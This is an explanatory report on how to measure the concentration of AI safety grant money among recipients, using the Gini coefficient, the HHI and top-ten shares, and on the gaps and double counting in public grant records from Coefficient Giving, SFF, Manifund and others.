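# How concentrated is AI safety philanthropy among its recipients?

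## What does it mean for grant money to be concentrated?

AI safety philanthropy is private giving to work that aims to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence. This work includes technical research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend, policy analysis, and training for people who want to enter the field. Nonprofits, university groups, small companies and individual researchers receive grants for it. How concentrated the giving is depends on how much of a year's money goes to the ten largest recipients, to organisations less than three years old, and to individuals.

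The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grant proposals, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million across 232 grants. The next largest funders are Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors ($60 million); the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or SFF, which organises grant rounds and in 2025 drew on Jaan Tallinn's money ($35 million); and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic ($30 million). Expected totals for 2026 are much larger, including $1 billion from Coefficient, though that sum covers catastrophic risks in general, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund describes many of its figures as best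 guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave to another.

On these numbers, giving is highly concentrated among funders. The eight funders with known totals for 2025 gave about $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient. Counting by donor instead of by funder would make giving look even more concentrated in 2026, since Moskovitz also supplies nearly half the money in SFF's main round that year. New donors have been slow to reduce this concentration. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

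Grant money can be concentrated among donors without being concentrated among recipients, and vice versa. SFF's main round in 2026 had two funders and recommended money for 114 organisations. The Astralis Foundation, a European funder, pools the gifts of "well over a dozen donors", none of them dominant, and in its first 18 months it gave more than $30 million to a little over fifteen grantees. The two kinds of concentration may still be linked. *Find funding fast*, a post about a new platform for public proposals, quotes the platform's makers as saying that a few large funds distribute most AI safety money in private and give small grants the least attention. If so, having only a handful of donors would tend to concentrate money among a few large recipients, though only figures on the recipients can show whether that happens.

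### The measures, on one example

Suppose a funder divides $100 million among five recipients, who get $60 million, $20 million, $10 million, $5 million and $5 million. Let T be the total, n the number of recipients, and s₁, s₂ and so on the recipients' shares of the total, largest first.

The simplest measure adds up the shares at the top. The top-ten share is

C₁₀ = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀

A top-ten share is easy to understand, but its meaning depends on the number of recipients. The example has only five, so its top-ten share is necessarily 100%, and the largest single share (60%) and the top-two share (80%) are more useful. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, chose 27 projects for its first AI safety programme. If every recipient got the same amount, ten of those projects would hold 37% of the money, while ten of SFF's 114 organisations would hold 9%. A top-ten share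 also doesn't show how the money is divided among the ten, just as the top-two share in the example would stay at 80% if the two largest recipients had 40% each instead of 60% and 20%.

The mean grant is T/n, here $20 million. The median grant, the middle one when grants are ordered by size, is $10 million. A mean well above the median usually indicates a few very large grants. Grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants, show this pattern on a small scale. Manifund lists eight of its grants for 2025, totaling $7.08 million. Their mean is $885,000, but five are $550,000 or less, so the median is at most $550,000.

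Economists show the whole distribution with a Lorenz curve. It ranks recipients from the least grant money to the most and plots the share of the total that each bottom fraction of them holds. In the example, the bottom 20% of recipients (one of the five) hold 5% of the money, the bottom 40% hold 10%, the bottom 60% hold 20%, the bottom 80% hold 40%, and all of them hold 100%. If the grants were equal, the plot would be a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the grants, the further the curve falls below that line.

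The Gini coefficient turns the sag into a number. It is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, the area under the example's curve is 0.25, and so the Gini is 0.25/0.5 = 0.50. One can skip the drawing and compute it directly. With y₁ for the smallest grant, y₂ for the next, up to yₙ for the largest,

G = 2(1·y₁ + 2·y₂ + … + n·yₙ) / (n·T) − (n + 1)/n

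For the five recipients, the sum in brackets is 425, so the Gini is 850/500 − 6/5 = 0.50. More intuitively, the Gini is half the average difference between the grants of two recipients picked at random, allowing the same one twice, divided by the mean grant. That average difference is $20 million here, which again gives 0.50. Equal grants give a Gini of 0, and the maximum is 1 − 1/n, or 0.80 for five recipients.

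The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) comes from competition law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) defines it as the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, with the shares in percentage points:

HHI = (100·s₁)² + (100·s₂)² + … + (100·sₙ)²

In the example, the index is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 4,150. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so the recipient of the $60 million accounts for 87% of the index. The index would be 10,000 if one recipient received all the money, and 10,000/n if n recipients received equal amounts.

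Few people have a feel for what 4,150 means, which is the reason to convert it into an effective number of recipients:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²) = 10,000 / HHI

Here N is 2.4. The funder gave to five recipients, but by this measure the money is as concentrated as if 2.4 recipients had shared it equally.

Antitrust labels for the HHI are an uncertain guide to how concentrated grant money is. The U.S. Department of Justice regards a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Its *Guideline 1* shows that five equal firms score 2,000, so the grants of a funder that split its budget evenly among five laboratories would count as highly concentrated. *Guideline 1* also explains that the agencies raised their thresholds in 2010 and have since returned to the older ones. The Nonprofit Open Data Collective, which computes the index from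 the revenues of American nonprofits, uses cut-offs of 1,500 and 2,500.

The HHI thresholds, including the one at 1,800, exist to flag mergers that might lessen competition, so they have no special meaning for grants. A research group that receives 60% of a funder's money has no customers to overcharge, and the funder can stop funding it the next year. The HHI of one list of grants can still usefully be compared with that of another.

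### What tiny grants do to the figures

The funder could now give another $5 million, either to five new recipients who get $1 million each or as a hundred grants of $50,000.

| | Five recipients | Five more, $1 million each | A hundred more, $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $100 million | $105 million | $105 million |
| Largest share | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| Mean grant | $20 million | $10.5 million | $1 million |
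| Median grant | $10 million | $3 million | $50,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| HHI | 4,150 | 3,769 | 3,764 |
| Effective number of recipients | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

By the Gini, the money has become much more unequally spread. By the HHI, it has become slightly less concentrated. Both calculations are correct.

If the five newcomers had received nothing, the HHI would stay at 4,150 because no share of the money would change, but the Gini would rise because half the recipients would now hold nothing. Adding k recipients of zero to a list of n changes a Gini of G to (nG + k)/(n + k), which here is (2.5 + 5)/10 = 0.75. Giving each newcomer $1 million lowers the Gini to 0.69. The same $5 million lowers the HHI because it raises the total, which multiplies every older share by 100/105. That reduces the index to 3,764, and the newcomers' squared shares add about 5 points.

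Databases of AI safety grants have begun to fill up with very small grants. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, started making grants at scale in 2026. By 1 November of that year, Manifund had counted 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15 million in total, only 27 of them from before 2026. Most were "rapid grants", which averaged just under $3,000. BlueDot's list is one of the sources for Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants from many funders.

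Adding recipients of very small grants to a database raises its Gini coefficient, even if the existing recipients' funding stays the same. For example, if a hypothetical database of 400 recipients has a Gini of 0.80, adding 1,200 recipients of negligible sums raises it to 0.95. This could look like a sharp shift in funding towards the biggest organisations. Comparing Ginis between years or funders therefore requires a common floor, such as excluding every grant below $10,000. The top-ten share and the HHI hardly need a floor, because very small grants barely affect them.

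No measure works well when a large grant is missing from the data. If the $60 million grant were missing from the original five, the HHI would drop from 4,150 to 3,438 and the Gini from 0.50 to 0.31.

### Who the recipient is

All these formulas start from a list of recipients, and there are three sensible ways to define a recipient. It can be the named project that the grant funds, the legal payee that receives the money, or the controlling group that decides how to spend it, however many legal entities that group runs.

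Legal payees often don't correspond one-to-one with the groups doing the work. A project without charitable status usually takes its money through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers funds for others, so several unrelated projects can share one payee. A single group can also count as two payees, for example when one leadership team runs a research charity and a separate advocacy body.

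According to *Guideline 1*, combining two entries with shares of a and b percentage points raises the HHI by 2ab. Suppose the $10 million project and one of the $5 million projects in the original example use the same fiscal sponsor. Counting by legal payee then adds 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 points, for an HHI of 4,250. If instead the same people control the recipients of the $60 million and the $20 million, counting by group adds 2 × 60 × 20 = 2,400 points. This raises the HHI to 6,550 and lowers the effective number of recipients from 2.4 to 1.5.

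The Gini can again move in the opposite direction. Merging the 10 and the 5 lowers it from 0.50 to 0.425, because the list loses one of its small entries and the remaining entries are more even. So an analyst who switches from projects to payees may report more or less concentration from the same payments, depending on the measure.

The group that controls an organisation can also change over time. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes Timaeus, a research organisation that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people giving through Manifund. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient, the funder's largest AI safety grant. An analyst who groups grants by present control would count the 2023 money as going to one of the field's largest recipients, although Timaeus was tiny and new at the time. To study whether new organisations get funded, it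 makes more sense to group recipients by who controlled them on the date of the grant. Present control is the better basis for studying who controls the money today.

Some recipients also make grants. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years, and BlueDot makes small grants of its own. An analyst can count BlueDot as one large recipient or count the hundreds of small recipients it funds, but counting both would count some dollars twice. Tracing Coefficient's money to those small recipients is also hard, because BlueDot has raised $71 million in total and nothing ties any of BlueDot's rapid grants to a particular donor.

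### Counting grants and counting dollars

Measuring concentration among recipients requires adding up the grants each one received. This makes little difference in SFF's main round for 2026, which made 115 grants to 114 organisations, but it matters more elsewhere. Manifund gives some people, called regrantors, a budget to award on their own judgement. Its record for one regrantor shows two grants in April 2026, of $100,000 and $50,000, to the same appeal for bridge funding by Lyptus Research. Counting these as grants to two recipients would make the money look more widely spread than it was. Sources can also differ slightly on a single year of one funder's grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* covers 89 organisations, while Manifund's bulletin lists 88 grants.

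The bigger mistake is to confuse the share of grants with the share of money. Most BlueDot grants are for a few thousand dollars, but its 95 career transition grants, for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, average about $59,000. They make up 7% of its grants and 62% of its money. Any claim about individuals and organisations across the whole field will also depend on which share is used, since grant sizes vary far more there.

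### Choosing a measure

The largest recipient's share and the top ten recipients' combined share, measured in dollars with organizations under the same control counted as one, are useful for judging whether the field depends on a few institutions and would suffer if one of them failed or went astray. The HHI and the effective number of recipients are useful for comparing funders or years, because they account for every recipient without letting the small ones dominate.

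The Gini coefficient is the right measure of how unequal grants are among those who received one. Including unsuccessful applicants can change it greatly. In 2026 the platform grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. If all 33 had received the same amount, the Gini would have been 0 among recipients, but 0.94 with the 548 unsuccessful applicants counted as zeros. For an applicant, the median grant is more informative than any of these figures, provided they also know the odds of getting a grant.

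None of the measures reflects a recipient's age or legal form. In the five-recipient example, the HHI would be 4,150 whether the $60 million went to a long-established institute or a new company. The share of money going to young organisations, or to individuals, is a simple fraction of the total, but computing it requires looking up each organisation's founding date and deciding which recipients are individuals.

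## What do the public grant records contain, and can they be combined?

Calculating these measures for the whole field requires a table of every grant, which nobody publishes. Some funders list their grants online, but they use different columns and different rules for when a grant counts as made. Others publish almost nothing. Several people have merged the lists into databases, which work well for looking up one organisation's funding but are less reliable for calculating totals.

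### What the funders publish

Coefficient Giving keeps a separate grants database for each of its funds. Manifund takes its AI safety figures from two of them, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund (189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025) and the global catastrophic risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund (43 grants worth $85.0 million). According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the databases hold "the vast majority" of each fund's grants, and entries typically appear within a few months. Some entries combine several similar grants.

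An older version of the AI list, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, has columns for each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. One grant to the University of Texas at Austin has no amount, and $20,000 in competition prizes has no organisation. The list has no column for the length of a grant, although some grants run for two or three years.

Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* explains that the funder leaves some grants off the list because a hostile government might target the grantee, because opponents of contentious political work might use the information, or because the grantee wants privacy. Policy groups are therefore more likely to be missing than university laboratories. Since 2023, most entries for individuals have omitted the person's name, and some of the largest recent AI grants aren't in the databases.

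The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) tables are better for measuring concentration because they have separate columns for the project and the charity that receives the money. They also give the donor, amount and purpose, but no date beyond the name of the round. The amounts are recommendations, some of which might never become grants, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Of the $34.33 million in that announcement, $6.15 million had already gone out as Speculation Grants, which are quick advances made before the round ends. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Jaan Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Nearly all the rest was still awaiting payment.

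EA Funds' database covers its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. In *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database*, calebp (2022) listed the database's fields as the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the payout. Users can also filter the *Grants Database* by date and download the whole list as a spreadsheet.

The database covers only grants that EA Funds has made public. By Manifund's count, it holds 700 LTFF grants worth $30.6 million, while a payout chart from EA Funds shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The missing grants average about $40,000 and the listed ones about $44,000, so the omissions probably have little effect on estimates of how LTFF divided its money. Late publication is a bigger problem for recent years. In the second half of October 2026, seven grants from the first quarter appeared in the database, raising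 LTFF's recorded total for the year from $0.3 million to $0.69 million.

Grants made on Manifund's own platform have the most detailed records. Manifund shows who gave to a project, how much and often why, and the total the project has raised. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received $135,000 from four regrantors there and $238,000 overall. However, the totals shown can include more than completed donations. On 1 November 2026, the page for the Falcon Fund, one of Manifund's programmes, showed $272,000 in contributions, of which only $163,000 was in completed donations.

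The Future of Life Institute lists its recipients and amounts once a year, and it published its 2025 page in July 2026. Schmidt Sciences reported more than $10 million for the 27 projects in its first AI safety cohort, an average of about $370,000 per project, but the total doesn't show how evenly it divided the money. It hasn't published a date or total for a second cohort of 21 projects. Manifund could date that cohort to early 2026 only because two universities had announced their awards. BlueDot reported 1,181 rapid grants worth $3.5 million, but its browsable list that day included only 851, worth $2.09 million.

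Tax filings can be used to check these voluntary lists. Most larger American charities file an annual return, Form 990, which lists the domestic organisations to which they gave more than $5,000, with each recipient's tax number and the amount and purpose of the grant. The tax number identifies the legal payee whatever name a funder uses. But the form gives only totals for grants to individuals and leaves out the names of foreign recipients. With extensions, a charity can file it more than ten months after its financial year ends.

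Coefficient's grants are hard to find in these filings. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that the company employing most of its staff generally recommends grants to other bodies instead of paying them directly. These bodies include the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. The last two also pay out money for many unrelated donors, so an analyst who finds a grant to an AI laboratory in their returns can't easily tell whose money it was. Inside Philanthropy, a news outlet that covers charitable giving, pointed out in 2024 that when billionaires give through companies and donor-advised funds, outsiders can't know whether a public grants database is complete.

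### Funders with little or no list

Five large funders publish few itemised grants or none. The sums below come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No list of the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A count of 18 organisations that one of its funds supported in nine months |
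| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A grants page; sizes run from $100,000 to $15 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A few named grantees, no totals on its own site |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Running totals, and the grants it makes through Manifund |

These funders account for $105 million of the $566 million that funders with known totals gave in 2025, or 19%. For 2026, they account for $690 million of an expected $1.85 billion, or 37%. The 2026 figures are rough because Longview's comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Coefficient's isn't all for AI. Still, a larger share of the field's money will probably be missing from grant lists in 2026 than in 2025.

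Leaving these funders out could make the money look more or less concentrated, depending partly on the size of their grants. Astralis's early grants averaged about $2 million, and Macroscopic has made grants of up to $15 million. The Tactical Opportunities Fund reports more than 150 grants from a little over $30 million raised, so its typical grant must be far smaller. The effect also depends on whether the money goes to organisations that Coefficient already funds heavily.

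### The compilations

Vipul Naik started developing the Donations List Website in January 2017. It has a page for each donor, each recipient and each donor-recipient pair, so an organisation that both gives and receives money has two pages. In *Donations List Website*, Rice, who helped build the site, described using it to look for indirect funding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by searching for organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy and then donated to MIRI. An analyst has to trace money in the same way to avoid counting a dollar twice. Rice also noted that the same cause could appear under several labels and that the site was not updated on a fixed schedule.

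Weinberg and Austin (2023) introduced *OpenBook*, a searchable site of about 4,000 grants from donors linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Most of the data came from Naik's site. In reply to a question under the announcement, they said they had removed some gifts from the Gates Foundation and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin that "dominated the data but weren't very EA". This makes sense for a browsing tool, but in a study of concentration, removing gifts because they are large would bias the answer downwards. An analyst should decide which causes to include before looking at grant sizes.

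Brian Foerster built the EA Grants Database to need little upkeep. A script that runs in seconds collects the data from funders' own pages. Foerster announced the database on 8 February in *EA Grants Database* (2026), and readers found two faults within days. One noticed that the smallest grants all looked like parsing errors, where the script had misread the source and created grants that never existed. Another found no Coefficient grants after September, although Coefficient's own pages showed newer ones. Foerster fixed both faults quickly.

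Spurious tiny grants would mainly have distorted the Gini, as real ones do. Losing several months of the largest funder's grants could have changed the top-ten share and the HHI as well.

The largest compilation is Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in over 4,500 grants, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. By 1 November Manifund counted $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. The original entries averaged about $620,000, but the total rose by roughly $1.75 million for each grant added. Some very large grants must have been added, or the amounts of existing ones must have increased, so an analysis of the August data may not hold for the November data.

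Trace gets most of its data from programs that regularly copy grants from the funders' pages and convert them to a common format. Its listed sources include every primary record described above, as well as tax returns, the Donations List Website, recipients' own statements about their funding, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the British government, so a study of philanthropy should exclude its grants. Anyone can download the data, and the code is open.

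The cause labels are another source of error. The full records copied from Coefficient and EA Funds include grants for animal welfare and other causes, so a user who wants only AI safety grants has to filter by label. Manifund warns that AI assigns most of these labels and that they may be wrong. Errors matter most for large grants, since one mislabelled $10 million grant could put an organisation with no connection to AI safety among the ten largest recipients, or remove one that belongs there.

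Trace also contains estimates for funders that don't report their giving. Manifund marks these as estimates and calls them "best guesses". Trace has 49 records totalling $47 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which says it has raised more than $30 million. Only 9% of the $47 million is itemised, leaving about $43 million with no listed recipients.

Such an estimate is reasonable in a chart of how much funders give, but in a table of recipients it looks like one very large recipient. Treating the unitemised money this way would give the fund an effective number of recipients of about 1.2, even though it has made more than 150 grants. Leaving out the estimate avoids this mistake but also omits 91% of the fund's giving.

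### What goes wrong when lists are added together

The best-known problem is regranting. Coefficient's list includes $25.6 million for BlueDot, and BlueDot's list includes $9.15 million in grants to others. Suppose all of BlueDot's grants came out of Coefficient's money. BlueDot's share of the $25.6 million is then 100% if we count first recipients, but 64% ($16.45 million) if we count where the money ended up. Adding the two lists counts the $9.15 million twice and gives a total of $34.75 million, of which BlueDot appears to hold 74%.

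Double counting therefore makes money look less concentrated than it would if only first recipients were counted. If the regranting organisation is large, double counting also makes money look more concentrated than it would if only final recipients were counted. It tends to raise the Gini coefficient too, because regranting usually produces many small grants. Double counting is a common problem. Open Philanthropy once gave EA Funds $4,929,000 to regrant through its Infrastructure Fund, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The LTFF is spending most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders give together.

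A grant can also appear twice without any regranting. If Coefficient recommends a grant and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation pays it, a database could list it under both funders, once from Coefficient's page and once from the foundation's tax return. The recipient's announcement could add a third copy. Since big grants are announced more often, these duplicates probably exaggerate concentration.

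Grant records also mix promises with payments. MIRI's $1.61 million from SFF in 2025 included a $1.39 million pledge, which it could claim only by raising an equal sum from others by the end of the year. Compilations can lose this distinction. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Flourishing Future Foundation (FFF)* combines an SFF grant of $30,000 and a conditional pledge of $270,000 into one grant of $300,000, though a note mentions the pledge.

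In SFF's 2025 round, such pledges lowered the top ten recipients' share by about two percentage points, because they were spread over 29 recipients and some of the largest grants had none. The difference between promises and payments is much bigger at the OpenAI Foundation, which had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September 2026 and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports that Manifund cites. Counting approvals would make the Foundation's recipients look far larger than organisations whose funding is recorded only when they receive it.

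Multi-year grants distort annual figures in a more predictable direction, overstating the year of award and understating later years. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* records about $5.0 million over two years, and the $25.6 million grant in 2025 covers three years. Counting each grant in full in the year it was awarded gives BlueDot $5.0 million in 2024, $25.6 million in 2025 and nothing in 2026. Spreading each grant evenly over its term, starting in the year of award, gives $2.5 million, $11.0 million and $8.5 million.

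Recording a multi-year grant entirely in one year makes funding in that year look more concentrated. If a funder supports nine laboratories equally through three-year grants and renews three of them every year, a table for any one year shows three recipients and an HHI of 3,333. Spreading the grants over their terms gives nine recipients and an HHI of 1,111. The difference mostly disappears when an analyst adds up several years.

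Funders also change old records. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, and Manifund concluded that Coefficient re-dates or reclassifies some grants. If a large grant moves from one year to another, the first year will usually look less concentrated and the second more so. If someone merges an old download with a new one, the grant may be counted twice, once in each year, and a program that looks for exact duplicates won't catch it.

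Deletions from grant lists can also mislead. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation to one researcher and deleted the entry from its list, though the researcher had already received a Speculation Grant.

The same recipient often has several names. A group called Alignment in Complex Systems in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round became Alignment *of* Complex Systems in 2026, and its payee changed from Epistea, z.s. to Epistea US. The two versions of SFF's 2025 results also don't fully match. A $100,000 recommendation is for the Open Memetics Institute in the announcement but for Epistemic Garden in SFF's combined list of all rounds. The receiving charity is the same in both.

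Counting one recipient as several makes the money look less concentrated. The effect is largest for large organisations, because they receive grants from many funders and so their names are spelled in the most ways. Matching names too loosely makes the money look more concentrated, for example if a program merges all the projects that use one fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy's AI list includes $775,000 to the University of California, Berkeley and $59,400 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, both for the same laboratory, so neither the project nor the payee is enough on its own. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support* combines three grants to three payees for one research project into a single entry, with only the first payee in the entry's title.

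A program can misread the amounts because some entries contain more than one. In SFF's combined list for 2026, the amount for Lightcone Infrastructure is "$178,000 +$493,000‡ and $3,011,000". These are Tallinn's grant, his matching pledge and Dustin Moskovitz's grant, which total $3.68 million. A program that kept only the first number in each row would record $178,000 for Lightcone, the round's largest recipient. It would also overstate the top-ten share for the round by about ten percentage points, because Moskovitz's money made the overall distribution much more even than Tallinn's alone.

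Grant lists also leave out most equity investments, in which a funder buys part of a company. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF early on, plus $335,000 through Manifund. Manifund estimates that Apollo later raised about $20 million from investors. Coefficient also invests in AI safety companies, and by default it gives the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so the related grant in a list may be for malaria nets even though the cash went to the company. Coefficient's investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

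Leaving out equity investments probably makes AI safety money look less concentrated, since a few companies receive large sums this way. But investors may get their money back, and some are not philanthropists, so equity shouldn't simply be added to grant totals.

### Building a clean table

None of these problems makes the records useless, but an analyst has to make several decisions before computing anything.

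1. Download every list on the same day and keep the copies. Note the date next to any result, and treat the latest year as incomplete.
2. Decide which causes and funders count. SFF has no cause column, and its 2026 round includes $1.36 million for a longevity foundation. Check the label of every large grant by hand.
3. Give each grant one row, with separate columns for the funder, the body that paid, the named project, the legal payee and the group in control at the time. Record firm money and conditional pledges separately.
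4. Move estimates and unitemised totals to another sheet. They belong in the field's total but not in a ranking of recipients.
5. Remove duplicates. Look for similar amounts to the same recipient within about a year, not just identical rows, and prefer the funder's own record to a tax return or an announcement.
6. Mark every recipient that makes grants itself. To count first recipients, leave out its grants to others. To count final recipients, keep those grants and subtract them from what it received, but only where the records show whose money it passed on.
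7. Make a list of alternative names. Use tax numbers where they exist, and check at least the fifty largest recipients by hand, since mistakes there do the most damage.
8. Record how long each grant lasts and calculate annual results twice, once with the full amount in the year of award and once with it spread over the term. Keep equity in a table of its own.

The last step is to work out how much the missing money could change the answer. Let u be the fraction of all money that has no itemised recipient, and C the top-ten share of the itemised money. The top-ten share of all the money must then lie between

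C(1 − u) and C(1 − u) + u

Suppose the ten largest recipients received 50% of the itemised money, and treat everything from the five funders in the table above as unitemised. The true top-ten share could then be anywhere from 41% to 59% with the 2025 totals, and from 31% to 69% with those expected for 2026. The lower figure in each range applies if the missing money went in small amounts to recipients outside the top ten, and the upper figure if all of it went to the ten largest.

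## What have earlier analyses measured?

Analysts have tallied AI safety funding since at least 2017, but nobody appears to have published a top-ten share, a Gini coefficient or a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for grant recipients. Most analyses break the funding down by funder, research topic or cause. A few contain enough detail to set rough limits on how concentrated it was among recipients. Comparing the analyses also shows how much estimates of concentration depend on which grants are included.

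### Budgets of organisations

The earliest analysis, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), came closest to counting by recipient. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) from superintelligent machines. The Centre tried to count money when an organisation spent it, not when a funder announced it.

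Total spending in 2014 was $1.75 million. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley accounted for nearly all of it, in roughly equal parts. That gives an effective number of recipients of about 2 and an HHI of about 5,000.

Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By then, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. MIRI spent $1.75 million in 2016, as much as the whole field had two years earlier and 27% of that year's total. Its squared share is 0.071, so the effective number of recipients was at most 14, however evenly the others divided the rest. If no other organisation spent more than MIRI, the number was at least about 4. Spending was less concentrated than in 2014, but far from evenly split among these organisations.

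Some of the change came from salaries at technology companies. The Centre assumed that a safety researcher at a company such as Google DeepMind cost $300,000 a year, so one who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much. Several key people had made such moves, which spread the estimated spending across more organisations without adding people to do the work. Company spending also isn't philanthropy, and leaving it out would raise MIRI's share.

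Using budgets avoids most of the double counting that regranting causes. For example, the Centre listed one strategy research programme under FHI, although Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for it through the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The timing of spending was harder to get right. FLI had funded most of the academic technical research, and the Centre assumed that every FLI grantee spent 37% of its grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Those figures may have been about right on average, but individual grants must have differed.

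The Centre was concerned that ideas were concentrated as well as money. MIRI's research agenda was still the largest coherent one, and the Centre recommended developing people who could lead work on other agendas, "for the sake of diversity of approach".

### Totals by funder

Later analysts mostly worked from the funders' grant databases. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), which he updated in January 2025, was meant to help people find money for their work, so he gave a total for each funder. For 2024 he counted $111.2 million:

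- $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy
- $13.2 million from SFF, out of $19.9 million that it gave to all causes
- $10 million from the US National Science Foundation
- $9.9 million from Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme run by OpenAI
- $14.5 million from all others, including FLI and the LTFF

The list mixes philanthropy with government and company money. Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the National Science Foundation's two-year programme, so some of the money for that government programme was also philanthropic.

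These totals give an effective number of funders of 2.8, but they don't show who received the money.

The overview's grant sizes are more informative. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at $257,000 and its mean at $1.67 million, compared with $100,000 and $274,000 for SFF. Half of a funder's grants are no larger than the median, so the smaller half of Open Philanthropy's grants accounted for at most 257,000 / (2 × 1,670,000), or about 8%, of its AI safety money. The same calculation gives at most about 18% for SFF.

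The share of money in the smaller half of grants also sets a minimum for the Gini coefficient. If that share is L, the Gini is at least 0.5 − L, because the Lorenz curve can't rise above the straight lines that join the point (0.5, L) to its ends. Open Philanthropy's Gini was therefore at least 0.42 and SFF's at least 0.32. The true values were probably a good deal higher, since grants within each half also differ in size. But these are Ginis across grants, so an organisation with several grants counts several times. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, for example, received money from Open Philanthropy in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

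One gift could greatly change how concentrated the funding appears. McAleese's chart leaves out $665 million in cryptocurrency that FLI received in 2021, nearly twice the $336 million that he estimated Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety since 2017. If the gift were counted as AI safety funding, FLI would have received more than all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grantees combined. An analysis of final recipients would include only the money FLI had spent or passed on, which is far less.

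### One funder's 2024 giving, counted four ways

Published figures for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million. The lowest is from Tom Barnes, who went through its grants in October 2024 and counted those for technical research. Open Philanthropy itself gave a figure of about $50 million for technical safety that year. McAleese's $63.6 million also came from the public database, but he used a broader definition that included groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the highest figure, $168 million in commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

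| Figure for 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $28 million | Technical research grants found by October |
| About $50 million | Technical safety, by the funder's own account |
| $63.6 million | AI safety grants found by January 2025 |
| $168 million | Commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |

Differences in definition could explain most of the $104 million gap between the two highest figures. Fieldbuilding, which means training people and helping them enter the field, probably accounts for a large part of it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), a team separate from its AI risks team handled this work, funding courses, mentorship, career coaching and media production. McAleese set out to count research, so he may have left out much of that team's giving.

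The database also generally omits grants that Open Philanthropy recommends to donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Across all causes, other donors supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. If they supplied the same share of the $168 million, they account for about $25 million, or about a quarter of the gap. Grants that appeared in the database after January 2025, or never appeared, would explain some of the rest. No one has published a reconciliation, so the size of each part is uncertain.

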